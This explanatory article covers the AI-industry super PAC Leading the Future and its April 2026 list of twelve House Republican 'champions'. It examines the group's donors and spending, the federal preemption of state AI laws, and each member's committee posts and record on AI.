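# Leading the Future's "House GOP Champions": the AI super PAC's April 2026 list of Republican incumbents

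## Who made the endorsements, and what a super PAC endorsement is

Leading the Future is an American political committee that works to elect politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Nearly all its disclosed money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. On 16 April 2026, ahead of November's congressional elections, the group named twelve Republican members of the House of Representatives it supports, calling them its "First Round of House GOP Champions" (GOP is a nickname for the Republican Party). The group wants Congress to pass a single set of AI rules, which it calls a national framework, to replace the differing laws that states have begun to write.

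### What a super PAC may and may not do

Leading the Future is a super PAC (political action committee). According to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, but it cannot donate to them or coordinate with their campaigns.

Two 2010 court rulings made this possible. In Citizens United v. FEC, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend without limit on independent messages about candidates. In SpeechNow.org v. FEC, an appeals court struck down limits on individual contributions to groups that spend only on such independent messages. The FEC (the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law) applied both rulings that year and let a committee solicit unlimited contributions. According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*,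 corporations, unions and other committees may also give without limit, but foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not give at all.

A super PAC's spending in support of a candidate is called an independent expenditure. Under the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, the money must pay for a communication, such as a television advert or a mailing, that expressly urges voters to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate. Wording like "Smith for Congress" is enough, and a message without such words also qualifies if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone. The committee must also act without consulting the candidate or the party. If it bases an advert on plans that a campaign has privately shared with it, the advert can become a coordinated communication, which counts against contribution limits.

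A super PAC's endorsement states a preference and involves no spending by itself. No rule obliges the super PAC to buy adverts for the candidates it endorses, and the law forbids it to give money to their campaigns. One endorsed member may therefore get a large advertising campaign and another only a press release, and nobody outside the group can tell on the day of the announcement which members will get adverts. Readers can check later whether money followed, because committees must itemise independent expenditures on Schedule E of their regular FEC reports and also file 24-hour and 48-hour reports on them.

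How much such help could matter depends partly on the district. A safe seat is one that independent raters expect one party to win easily in the general election, so the only likely contest is that party's primary. An open seat is one whose current holder is not running again. By January 2026 the network had entered two congressional races, both for open seats, one in Texas and one in New York.

The group's main demand is preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an edge, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The Washington news outlet NOTUS described the phrase "national framework" as "an AI industry euphemism for blocking states' ability to enforce AI legislation". That description is hostile but hard to fault on substance, since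 a federal law that left state laws in place would not give the industry the single set of rules it asks for. Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025, with members of both parties opposed.

### The network and the people who run it

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 and went public ten days later. Its launch release, which the business site Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described a group of federal and state super PACs for elections alongside nonprofits for policy work, including scorecards of legislators and "rapid response" campaigns. By late 2026 the network's main parts were these:

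| Body | Legal form | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Takes in the large donations and passes money on |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Advertises for Republicans |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Advertises in Democratic contests |
| Build American AI | Nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Runs issue campaigns and need not name its donors |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Backs candidates who favour data-centre construction |

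Leading the Future published the April list, but a different committee buys the adverts for Republicans. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group filed with the FEC on 5 May, notes that Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures of its own. It had funded American Mission and Think Big, whose mission statements are nearly identical except for the name of the party. Someone who searched the FEC's records that spring for Leading the Future's own spending would have found none, and could have wrongly concluded that the network had not spent on candidates.

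Each arm received $5 million in transfers in December 2025 and another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. Each then got $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That brought each arm's total to $20 million by the end of June. A further $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a committee for state races.

Build American AI is harder to track. When it launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) cited a person familiar with its plans who said it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. A nonprofit of this kind may name a candidate in an issue advert and praise or criticise the candidate's record on AI. NOTUS reported that, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the only public disclosure it must make is an annual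 tax filing with the total it raised. The nonprofit could therefore help an endorsed member with little of that help appearing in the FEC's records.

Even the super PACs' filings may not show who was ultimately paid. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, alleges in a complaint that American Mission routed about 94 percent of its spending, and Think Big about 97 percent, through two companies formed on the same day in October 2025, and that these companies hide which vendors did the work. The filings must still name the candidate each advert supports or opposes.

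Build American AI launched Building the Future at the end of August 2026, so Building the Future played no part in the April announcement. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Building the Future had made $2.51 million in independent expenditures by 1 December, all to support one Senate candidate.

Two strategists lead the operation, one from each party. Zac Moffatt, the Republican, co-founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm. According to the launch release, the firm's clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in the House and Senate, so he came to the job with long-standing ties to those leaders. Josh Vlasto, the Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. He is also Think Big's treasurer.

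### Donors, and why the published totals differ

The FEC filings list few donors. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 records $25 million from a16z, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. The next *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for January to March, adds another $25 million from a16z. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to one of the party arms, Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, gave $250,000 directly to the other, American Mission.

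These gifts total $75.85 million, all but $850,000 of it from one firm and one married couple. This is the best-documented figure for what outside donors had given the network's federal super PACs when it announced its list. The larger totals in circulation all consist of this money plus other amounts.

The smallest of them, about $81 million, comes from the Tech Influence Watch tracker. Its page on the network, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, reaches that figure by adding $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But $5 million of the Think Big money was a transfer from Leading the Future, so the tracker seems to count that money twice, once when the donors gave it and again when it moved between committees. Without the transfer, the total is about $75.8 million.

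Campaign Legal Center's figure of over $125 million contains a bigger double count. The complaint lists $50 million from a16z, $25 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and contributions from the Brockmans and Perplexity, for a total of $125.1 million. But the filings label the founders' entries "partnership attribution", meaning they show how the firm's $50 million gift divides between its two partners. The founders did not give a second $50 million. Without the duplicate, the total is $75.1 million, exactly what Leading the Future had reported in contributions.

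The group itself had used the same number for something else. In January 2026 it told NOTUS that the super PACs and nonprofits together had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The super PACs' filings showed much less cash, which Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put at a combined $49.6 million. The nonprofit presumably held much of the other $20 million.

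Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that by April the group had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates. About $64 million of that does not appear as outside donations in the federal super PACs' filings. Build American AI probably accounts for much of it, since Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash at the end of August.

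Pledges may account for some of the rest. The launch release described more than $100 million as "committed" when Leading the Future had received $25.1 million. If the network had taken in $125 million by New Year, as it later announced, a16z's second $25 million, which arrived on 11 February, should have raised the total to at least $150 million, but the next announcement gave it as "more than $140 million". The January figure probably included money that donors had promised but not yet paid, though neither NOTUS nor Axios gave a breakdown that would settle this.

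Leading the Future had $51.1 million in the bank on 31 March, about two weeks before the announcement. That figure is a better guide than any of the totals above to what the group could have spent on its twelve Republicans.

### The Fairshake model

The network copied its design from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the AI donors as drawing on Fairshake's success. According to Citation Needed, the two networks share a strategist.

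The group starts with a fund much larger than any one race requires. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it then spends on friendly candidates in both parties and attacks candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes. Separate arms for each party make this easier, presumably because a Democrat would rather not take help from a committee that also advertises for Republicans. Much of the effect should come from races where the group spends nothing, because a legislator who has seen it attack a colleague and knows how much money it has left has a reason to be careful. This deterrent effect also gives the group a motive to publicise the largest total it can.

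In practice, the network punished only Democrats, spending $8.2 million against them and nothing against Republicans, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress. The network relied on rewards for Republicans, including the April list, which costs it little until it buys adverts.

A method built for crypto may not work for AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on", so the industry cannot count on a complacent public. Carson has an interest in saying so, but AI does differ from crypto in this way, and money has the most influence on questions that most voters ignore.

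Public First favours stronger AI safeguards and launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. It has a similar structure, with a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026, on the condition, Sledge reported, that the money not be spent on elections. By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Like Build American AI, the nonprofit is not legally required to name its donors.

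## Reading the announcement: the twelve names and Zac Moffatt's statement

Leading the Future gave its list first to Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, which published it on 16 April 2026. The twelve members were Representatives Emmer, Fry, Gill, Pfluger, McCormick, Joyce, Obernolte, Yakym, Jack, Moore, Haridopolos and Reschenthaler. The list was labelled "First Round", and ten more names followed on 22 May.

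The group seems to choose outlets to suit the audience. It had told Fox News first about its support for three Republican candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was the first to report, in May, that the group was endorsing three Democrats. Breitbart's readers lean heavily Republican, so Zac Moffatt, the network's Republican strategist, was presumably addressing Republican voters and officeholders.

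Moffatt's statement mentioned American leadership in AI, the Trump administration's "vision", a "national framework in Congress", "basic safety standards" and protecting children and families. It did not mention preempting state AI laws, which is the group's main demand.

Much of Moffatt's statement is the group's standard wording. On the same day, he and his Democratic counterpart, Josh Vlasto, told Axios that they choose candidates for "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. In May, Vlasto used almost the same words about the three Democrats and also mentioned the race against China. Moffatt added the tie to Trump for the Republican list; neither of the other two statements, as Axios quoted them, mentioned the president.

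### What "national framework" meant in April 2026

Congress first tried to block state AI laws without writing a framework to replace them. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. It was in section 43201 of a committee print (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), under a heading about modernising information technology. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. By then, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems "entered into interstate commerce", and its drafters had added an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties.

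The provision met resistance in the Senate, much of it from Republicans. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reported that its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic, agreed with its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting. At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium, according to the floor log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). Only Senator Thom Tillis voted no. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz must have voted to remove the provision he had championed.

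After a second attempt in Congress failed later that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws were to lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

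An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The federal government can sue or withhold money, but suits are slow and a state can decline the money. Trump therefore also told two advisers to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress. This limit on the president's power helps explain the words "in Congress" in Moffatt's statement, since the group wanted a statute and needed legislators to pass one.

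The White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 20 March 2026, four weeks before the list. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate the development of AI, penalise developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Congress would create no new body to regulate AI, leaving the work to existing agencies and "industry-led standards". The framework is a non-binding list of recommendations, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

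The administration also played down preemption when it addressed the public. The last of the recommendations' seven parts is about overriding state laws, but the accompanying release, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists only the first six as "key objectives", beginning with children. It mentions state laws afterwards, in a paragraph about applying the framework uniformly. Moffatt's silence on the subject fits that pattern and was probably prudent after the 99–1 vote and the Republican governors' opposition.

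In the House, one bill matched the phrase closely. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), in September 2025 "to provide a national framework". It would stop states from enforcing AI regulations for five years, in language that largely repeats the failed moratorium. The president would have 30 days to send Congress an action plan, including advice on whether to extend the ban. The bill gives federal agencies no new power to impose requirements on AI models, so much state regulation would lapse for those five years without a new federal rule to replace it.

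Baumgartner described the bill as narrower than its text. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), his office called it a moratorium on "new" state mandates that preserves basic consumer protection laws. But the text bars enforcement of "any law or regulation" of the relevant kind, old or new, and has no separate exemption for consumer protection. A general consumer law might survive because it does not regulate AI as such, though a court would have to decide that. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5388*, a tracking page last updated on 21 April 2026, shows the bill in committee with no cosponsors, so none of the twelve members had signed on.

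Other proposals were broader or less settled. The AI for America Act, a House bill of November 2025, aimed to coordinate federal AI strategy, modernise research infrastructure and remove regulatory barriers (Smith, 2025). Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium, released her own draft, the "Trump America AI Act", two days before the White House published its recommendations. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her draft generally reflected the same priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and its proposed repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Jay Obernolte, one of the twelve, had not yet introduced his bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu, which followed on 27 April, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026).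 Obernolte's draft with a three-year preemption clause came only in June, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported.

The four main texts would have treated state laws quite differently:

| Text | What would happen to state AI laws | State laws left alone |
|---|---|---|
| House-passed moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | Among others, laws imposing criminal penalties |
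| H.R. 5388, September 2025 | No enforcement for five years | Laws that make it easier to deploy AI; provisions carrying criminal penalties; rules for the state's own purchases and use |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions now, preemption by statute later | From the later statute: laws on child safety, on data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and on the state's own purchases and use |
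| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Preemption of "undue burdens", with no time limit given | General laws on children, fraud and consumer protection; zoning; rules for the state's own use |

A member could favour a "national framework in Congress" and mean any of these, or something else. The phrase does not distinguish Leading the Future's candidates from those of its rival, Public First. The Texas Tribune reported that two Texas candidates supported by Public First's super PACs in early 2026 also wanted national rules. Colin Allred, a Democrat, wanted a federal framework that does not preempt state rules. Alex Mealer, a Republican, wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to help write Trump's framework into law.

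The White House recommendations are still the most likely reference, since they were four weeks old and Moffatt had just invoked the administration. But their prospects were poor. Three days before the list came out, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described a federal standard as unlikely to pass that year, citing a crowded agenda and the approaching midterms.

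### What the other phrases commit anyone to

Almost every politician in the debate wants American leadership in AI. In the White House's version, this means removing rules, speeding up permits for data centres and opening federal datasets to companies. The recommendations also propose "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules. Allred also wanted to beat China, but partly through export controls on advanced chips. Supporting American leadership therefore does not commit a member to a position on whether to sell chips abroad or how strictly to regulate the companies at home.

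The Trump administration's "vision" is more specific because it can be checked against documents, though they differ in some details. In December Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state AI laws on "child safety protections". The March recommendations would spare states' "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for AI companions that talk to teenagers would clearly be safe from preemption under the December wording but might not be under the March wording. Somebody who endorses the vision could be endorsing either version, and Moffatt doesn't specify which in his statement.

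"Basic safety standards" is the vaguest of his phrases and probably the most important one for readers who worry about AI risk. It leaves open who would write the standards, which systems they would cover and whether companies could ignore them. The March recommendations contain little that would count as a safety standard for the most advanced models. Under them, Congress would make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand such models and plan for any concerns in consultation with developers. The recommendations include no requirement that developers test their models or report the results. Public First, by contrast, wants companies building advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing, and wants legal protection for employees who expose dangerous activity.

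Leading the Future's record in New York is a better guide to what it will accept. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), published in July, Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The group backed that law only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. It still spent heavily against Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version. So the group will accept some reporting duties and penalties, at about the level in New York's final law. That is more than the White House asked for, and it is hard to reconcile with a federal rule that states may not regulate AI development. The two positions are consistent only if the group wants Congress to adopt something like the final RAISE Act nationwide,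 which Moffatt did not propose.

On children and families, the White House does list measures. It wants Congress to give parents controls over privacy, screen time and content, and to require services that minors are likely to use to have "commercially reasonable" age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. Much of the argument over child safety is about liability, since suing is one of the main ways a harmed family can hold a company to account. Moffatt's phrase could describe a law with strong rights to sue or one with none.

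### One federal standard or many state ones

The main argument for preemption is the cost of compliance. A company that offers an AI product nationally may have to meet different rules in each state, which a start-up is less able to afford than a large firm. Trump made this argument in his December order, and Baumgartner's bill includes it among its findings. Another argument is that the federal government should set the rules because developers build a model in one place and people use it everywhere, so one state's rules can shape what residents of other states get. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, which are federal responsibilities.

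Trump also complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". This is the weakest part of the case, because it rests on a prediction about how one state might enforce one law. The claim that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate business beyond their borders does not require new legislation, because the task force can challenge those laws in court.

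Those who want to keep state laws argue mainly that states can act quickly and deal with local needs while Congress is gridlocked. The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that members had introduced hundreds of AI bills in the current Congress and that all had languished. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said states could already fight robocalls and deepfakes and pass safety laws for self-driving vehicles. Republicans have objected too. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led most Republican governors in a letter to Congress opposing the moratorium. Blackburn worried about its effect on state laws on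 children's online safety and consumer privacy.

The patchwork of state laws is a real problem, but it may be smaller than talk of fifty regimes suggests. Hochul's changes brought New York's law closer to California's, so two of the largest states moved towards a common standard without a federal requirement. Supporters of preemption can fairly answer that other states don't have to follow.

Most of the disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Lieu said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, instead put preemption first, saying that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". H.R. 5388 would preempt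 state laws and put almost nothing in their place. The March recommendations offer more on children, but they would remove the states' authority over developers of the most powerful models without giving those developers any federal duty. A reader who thinks those models are dangerous has good reason to object to that, even while accepting that one national law would be better than many state ones.

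### What the announcement leaves out

The announcement describes the twelve as part of a "broader ecosystem" of people who have "engaged with the industry". This is the closest it comes to explaining why they are on the list, and it explains very little. A member can engage with the industry by meeting executives, touring a data centre, questioning a company at a hearing or accepting a donation, and critics of AI companies do some of these things too. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic funds the rival network's nonprofit. The word "ecosystem" suggests familiarity and goodwill, and perhaps access, but it does not establish that the companies asked members for anything or that any member agreed to anything.

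Leading the Future gave no selection criteria beyond the "commitment" that Moffatt and Vlasto mentioned to Axios that day, and they did not explain how they measure it. Axios reported that another group, Innovation Council Action, which White House adviser David Sacks supports, planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. If those scores were published, an outsider could use them to check the group's choices, but an outsider can only guess at the reasons for the April list from the members' records.

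The announcement also lists no votes or pledges by the members, although "champions" implies past service or at least a promise of it. The members may have given private assurances, or the group may simply have decided that it liked them, and the published wording fits both. It does not bind any of the twelve to vote for preemption, and a member who later opposed a particular bill could truthfully say that nobody had announced a commitment to it.

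Finally, the group promised no adverts for the twelve incumbents and gave no spending figure, either for each member or for the group as a whole. By contrast, in the announcement to Fox News it had pledged $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, and said the money would buy broadcast, cable and digital adverts and direct mail. All three faced contested primaries in reliably Republican districts.

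## Checking the members' posts and records on AI

Whether the twelve members are "champions" depends on what they have done in Congress. Jay Obernolte is among the most active House Republicans on AI. August Pfluger has written a narrow AI bill, and Rich McCormick has publicly defended blocking state AI laws. The other nine have little record on AI, and for most of them the seats they hold are more informative than their public statements on the subject.

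### Posts and committees in April 2026

| Member | District | Party or caucus post | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Emmer | Minnesota 6 | Majority whip | Financial Services |
| Russell Fry | South Carolina 7 | – | Energy and Commerce; Judiciary |
| Brandon Gill | Texas 26 | – | Budget; Judiciary; Oversight |
| August Pfluger | Texas 11 | Chairman, Republican Study Committee | Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security |
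| Rich McCormick | Georgia 7 | – | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs; Science; Oversight |
| John Joyce | Pennsylvania 13 | – | Energy and Commerce |
| Jay Obernolte | California 23 | – | Budget; Energy and Commerce; Science |
| Rudy Yakym | Indiana 2 | – | Ways and Means; Transportation |
| Brian Jack | Georgia 3 | – | Oversight; Rules; Small Business |
| Moore (four possible members, see below) | – | – | – |
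| Mike Haridopolos | Florida 8 | – | Financial Services; Science |
| Guy Reschenthaler | Pennsylvania 14 | Chief deputy whip | Appropriations |

Most of the committee seats come from the Clerk of the House's *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States* (2025), dated 16 September 2025. Two newer seats, Yakym's on Transportation and McCormick's on Oversight, come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1135* (2026), which the House passed on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Committees of the House* (2026) indexes other committee resolutions the House passed that year, so one or two other seats may have changed by April. The Energy and Commerce seats are confirmed, because the Clerk of the House's *Committee on Energy and Commerce* still listed all four members in May.

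Four House Republicans have the surname Moore, so the surname alone does not show which one is on the list. Barry Moore of Alabama sits on the Agriculture and Judiciary committees, Blake Moore of Utah on Budget and Ways and Means, Riley Moore of West Virginia on Appropriations, and Tim Moore of North Carolina on Budget and Financial Services. None of them is on Energy and Commerce. Blake Moore is also vice chair of the House Republican Conference, which includes all House Republicans, so if he is the Moore on the list, it has one more leadership post than the table shows.

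As majority whip, Emmer finds out how Republicans intend to vote before a bill reaches the floor and tries to win over those who might vote no. He also warns the Speaker and the majority leader when a bill lacks the votes. A whip does not write legislation, and the majority leader sets the floor schedule. But with a majority of only a few seats, the whip's count can determine whether a bill comes up for a vote.

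The chief deputy whip helps run that operation and oversees the members who do much of the counting. Emmer gave Reschenthaler the job in 2023. The Clerk's list does not show the position because, for the majority, it marks only the Speaker, the majority leader and the whip.

Pfluger, by contrast, chairs the Republican Study Committee, a caucus that members join voluntarily and that cannot delay or amend bills. It is the largest conservative caucus in the House, according to Legis1's *The Donors Behind*, and most House Republicans belong to it. Its chairman can issue policy positions in its name and press the leadership to adopt them. The caucus's website still listed Pfluger as chairman in August 2026.

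### Which committees handle AI bills

Saying that a member "sits on a committee with jurisdiction over AI" means little, because so many committees have some. When Michael Baumgartner introduced H.R. 5388, the five-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, the House referred it to twelve committees, including Veterans' Affairs and Small Business, according to the U.S. Congress bill history. At least ten of the members on Leading the Future's list sit on one of those twelve, and so do a great many other Republicans.

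The Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science committees matter more than the rest. When the White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026, the three chairmen signed a statement with the Speaker and the majority leader promising to act on them (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026).

Energy and Commerce has the strongest claim of the three. Its Communications and Technology subcommittee covers "technology generally", according to the committee's *A Resolution Offered by Rep. Guthrie* (2025). The committee also wrote the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reported that the language first appeared in a staff memo two days before the committee debated its part of the budget bill. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Guthrie Announces 119th Energy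 and Commerce Republican Subcommittee Assignments* lists Fry, Joyce, Obernolte and Pfluger as members of the Communications and Technology subcommittee.

The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name. In September 2025, two days after Baumgartner introduced his bill, the subcommittee held a hearing on national and state rules, published as *AI at a Crossroads* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). In the hearing's full title, the choice was between a nationwide strategy and "Californication", which suggests that the majority opposed California-style state rules. The House Science Committee deals with research and technical standards. Its roster, published as *Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, includes Obernolte, McCormick and Haridopolos.

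The House Oversight Committee looks at how the government itself uses AI, the subject of a June 2025 hearing described in the committee's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Rules Committee, where Jack has a seat, sets the terms of debate for most major bills and decides which amendments members may offer. A member of Rules can therefore affect an AI bill without knowing much about AI, though the committee's majority nearly always does what the Speaker wants.

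### What each member has done on AI

**Obernolte** has by far the longest record. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House's bipartisan AI Task Force in the previous Congress. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls him "long the leading Republican voice on AI regulation". At a May 2025 hearing, he reminded colleagues of his task force role, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*.

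Most of his legislation in this Congress came after the list. His late-April bill with Rep. Ted Lieu, the American Leadership in AI Act, combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals on subjects such as technical standards, research and the government's use of AI, according to Lieu's office.

Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that Obernolte wrote his 269-page June draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published it to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Obernolte argued for the draft in an opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which ends by warning Congress not to wait.

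In July the pair introduced a separate bill for the most advanced models. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set requirements for developers based on their size, including model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. These requirements go beyond what the White House had asked Congress to impose on developers, so Obernolte does not always favor deregulation.

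None of these texts was public on 16 April. At that point, Leading the Future could see Obernolte's work on the task force and the prospect of a major bill, which Washington's AI policy community had been expecting for many weeks, according to IAPP. When the group later backed him in his June primary, it spoke of "proven legislative champions who have already demonstrated leadership on artificial intelligence", according to a report carried by the radio station WFMD. That description fits Obernolte but would be hard to apply to most of the other eleven incumbents.

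**Pfluger** chairs the Homeland Security subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence. His main AI bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, comes from that work. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist groups use generative AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Pfluger's 'GenAI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act' in Newsweek* (2025). The bill responds to concern that groups such as ISIS use generative AI to recruit, raise money and inspire attacks.

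Two Republicans joined Pfluger in introducing the bill, and Pablo José Hernández, the Democrat who represents Puerto Rico, signed on later, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* shows that the House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025 and that it went to a Senate committee the next day. A voice vote leaves no record of how individual members voted, and the House mostly uses voice votes for bills that few people oppose.

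Pfluger sounds positive about AI. In a statement quoted in *Legislation to Monitor AI Threats Up for House Vote* (Adams, 2025), he said it has "immense potential for good" but warned that terrorists were turning it into a weapon. However, the bill assigns work to a federal department and does not address the dispute over state laws. A supporter of strict state regulation could have voted for it, so backing the bill is weak evidence of support for a national framework.

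Before April 2026, **McCormick** defended preemption, Leading the Future's main demand, more clearly in public than anyone else on the list. He served on the AI Task Force, and on the evening of 21 May 2025, hours before the House passed the budget bill, he supported the ten-year moratorium at an industry event. He argued that it would help smaller developers compete, according to Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025). Leading the Future makes much the same argument about start-ups.

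**Emmer**, the House Majority Whip, is the most powerful person on the list and has said far less about AI than Obernolte. In late November 2026, the fifteen latest items on the Whip's news page dealt mostly with fraud, spending and the elections. One urged the Senate to pass the Clarity Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, and none was about AI. A politician who made AI a priority would probably have mentioned it in at least one of them, though fifteen items from one part of a year are not a full record and all of them postdate the list.

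Emmer may have contributed more to preemption than his public statements suggest. The budget bill that contained the moratorium passed by one vote, and his job was to find the votes. He would have done the same for any bill the leadership wanted, so this shows how useful he could be to the AI industry but not what he thinks of state AI laws.

**Fry** sits on Energy and Commerce and on Judiciary, an unusually good pair of committees for AI policy. Laurel Lee of Florida was the only other Republican on both in September 2025. But Fry's record on AI is slight. He has no prominent AI bill, and his seat on the full Judiciary Committee does not show that he took part in the September hearing.

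**Gill** is in his first term and sits on Judiciary, Oversight and Budget. Two of those committees hold hearings on AI, but he has no prominent bill or speech on the subject, and nothing in his public record explains why an AI group would put him in its first dozen.

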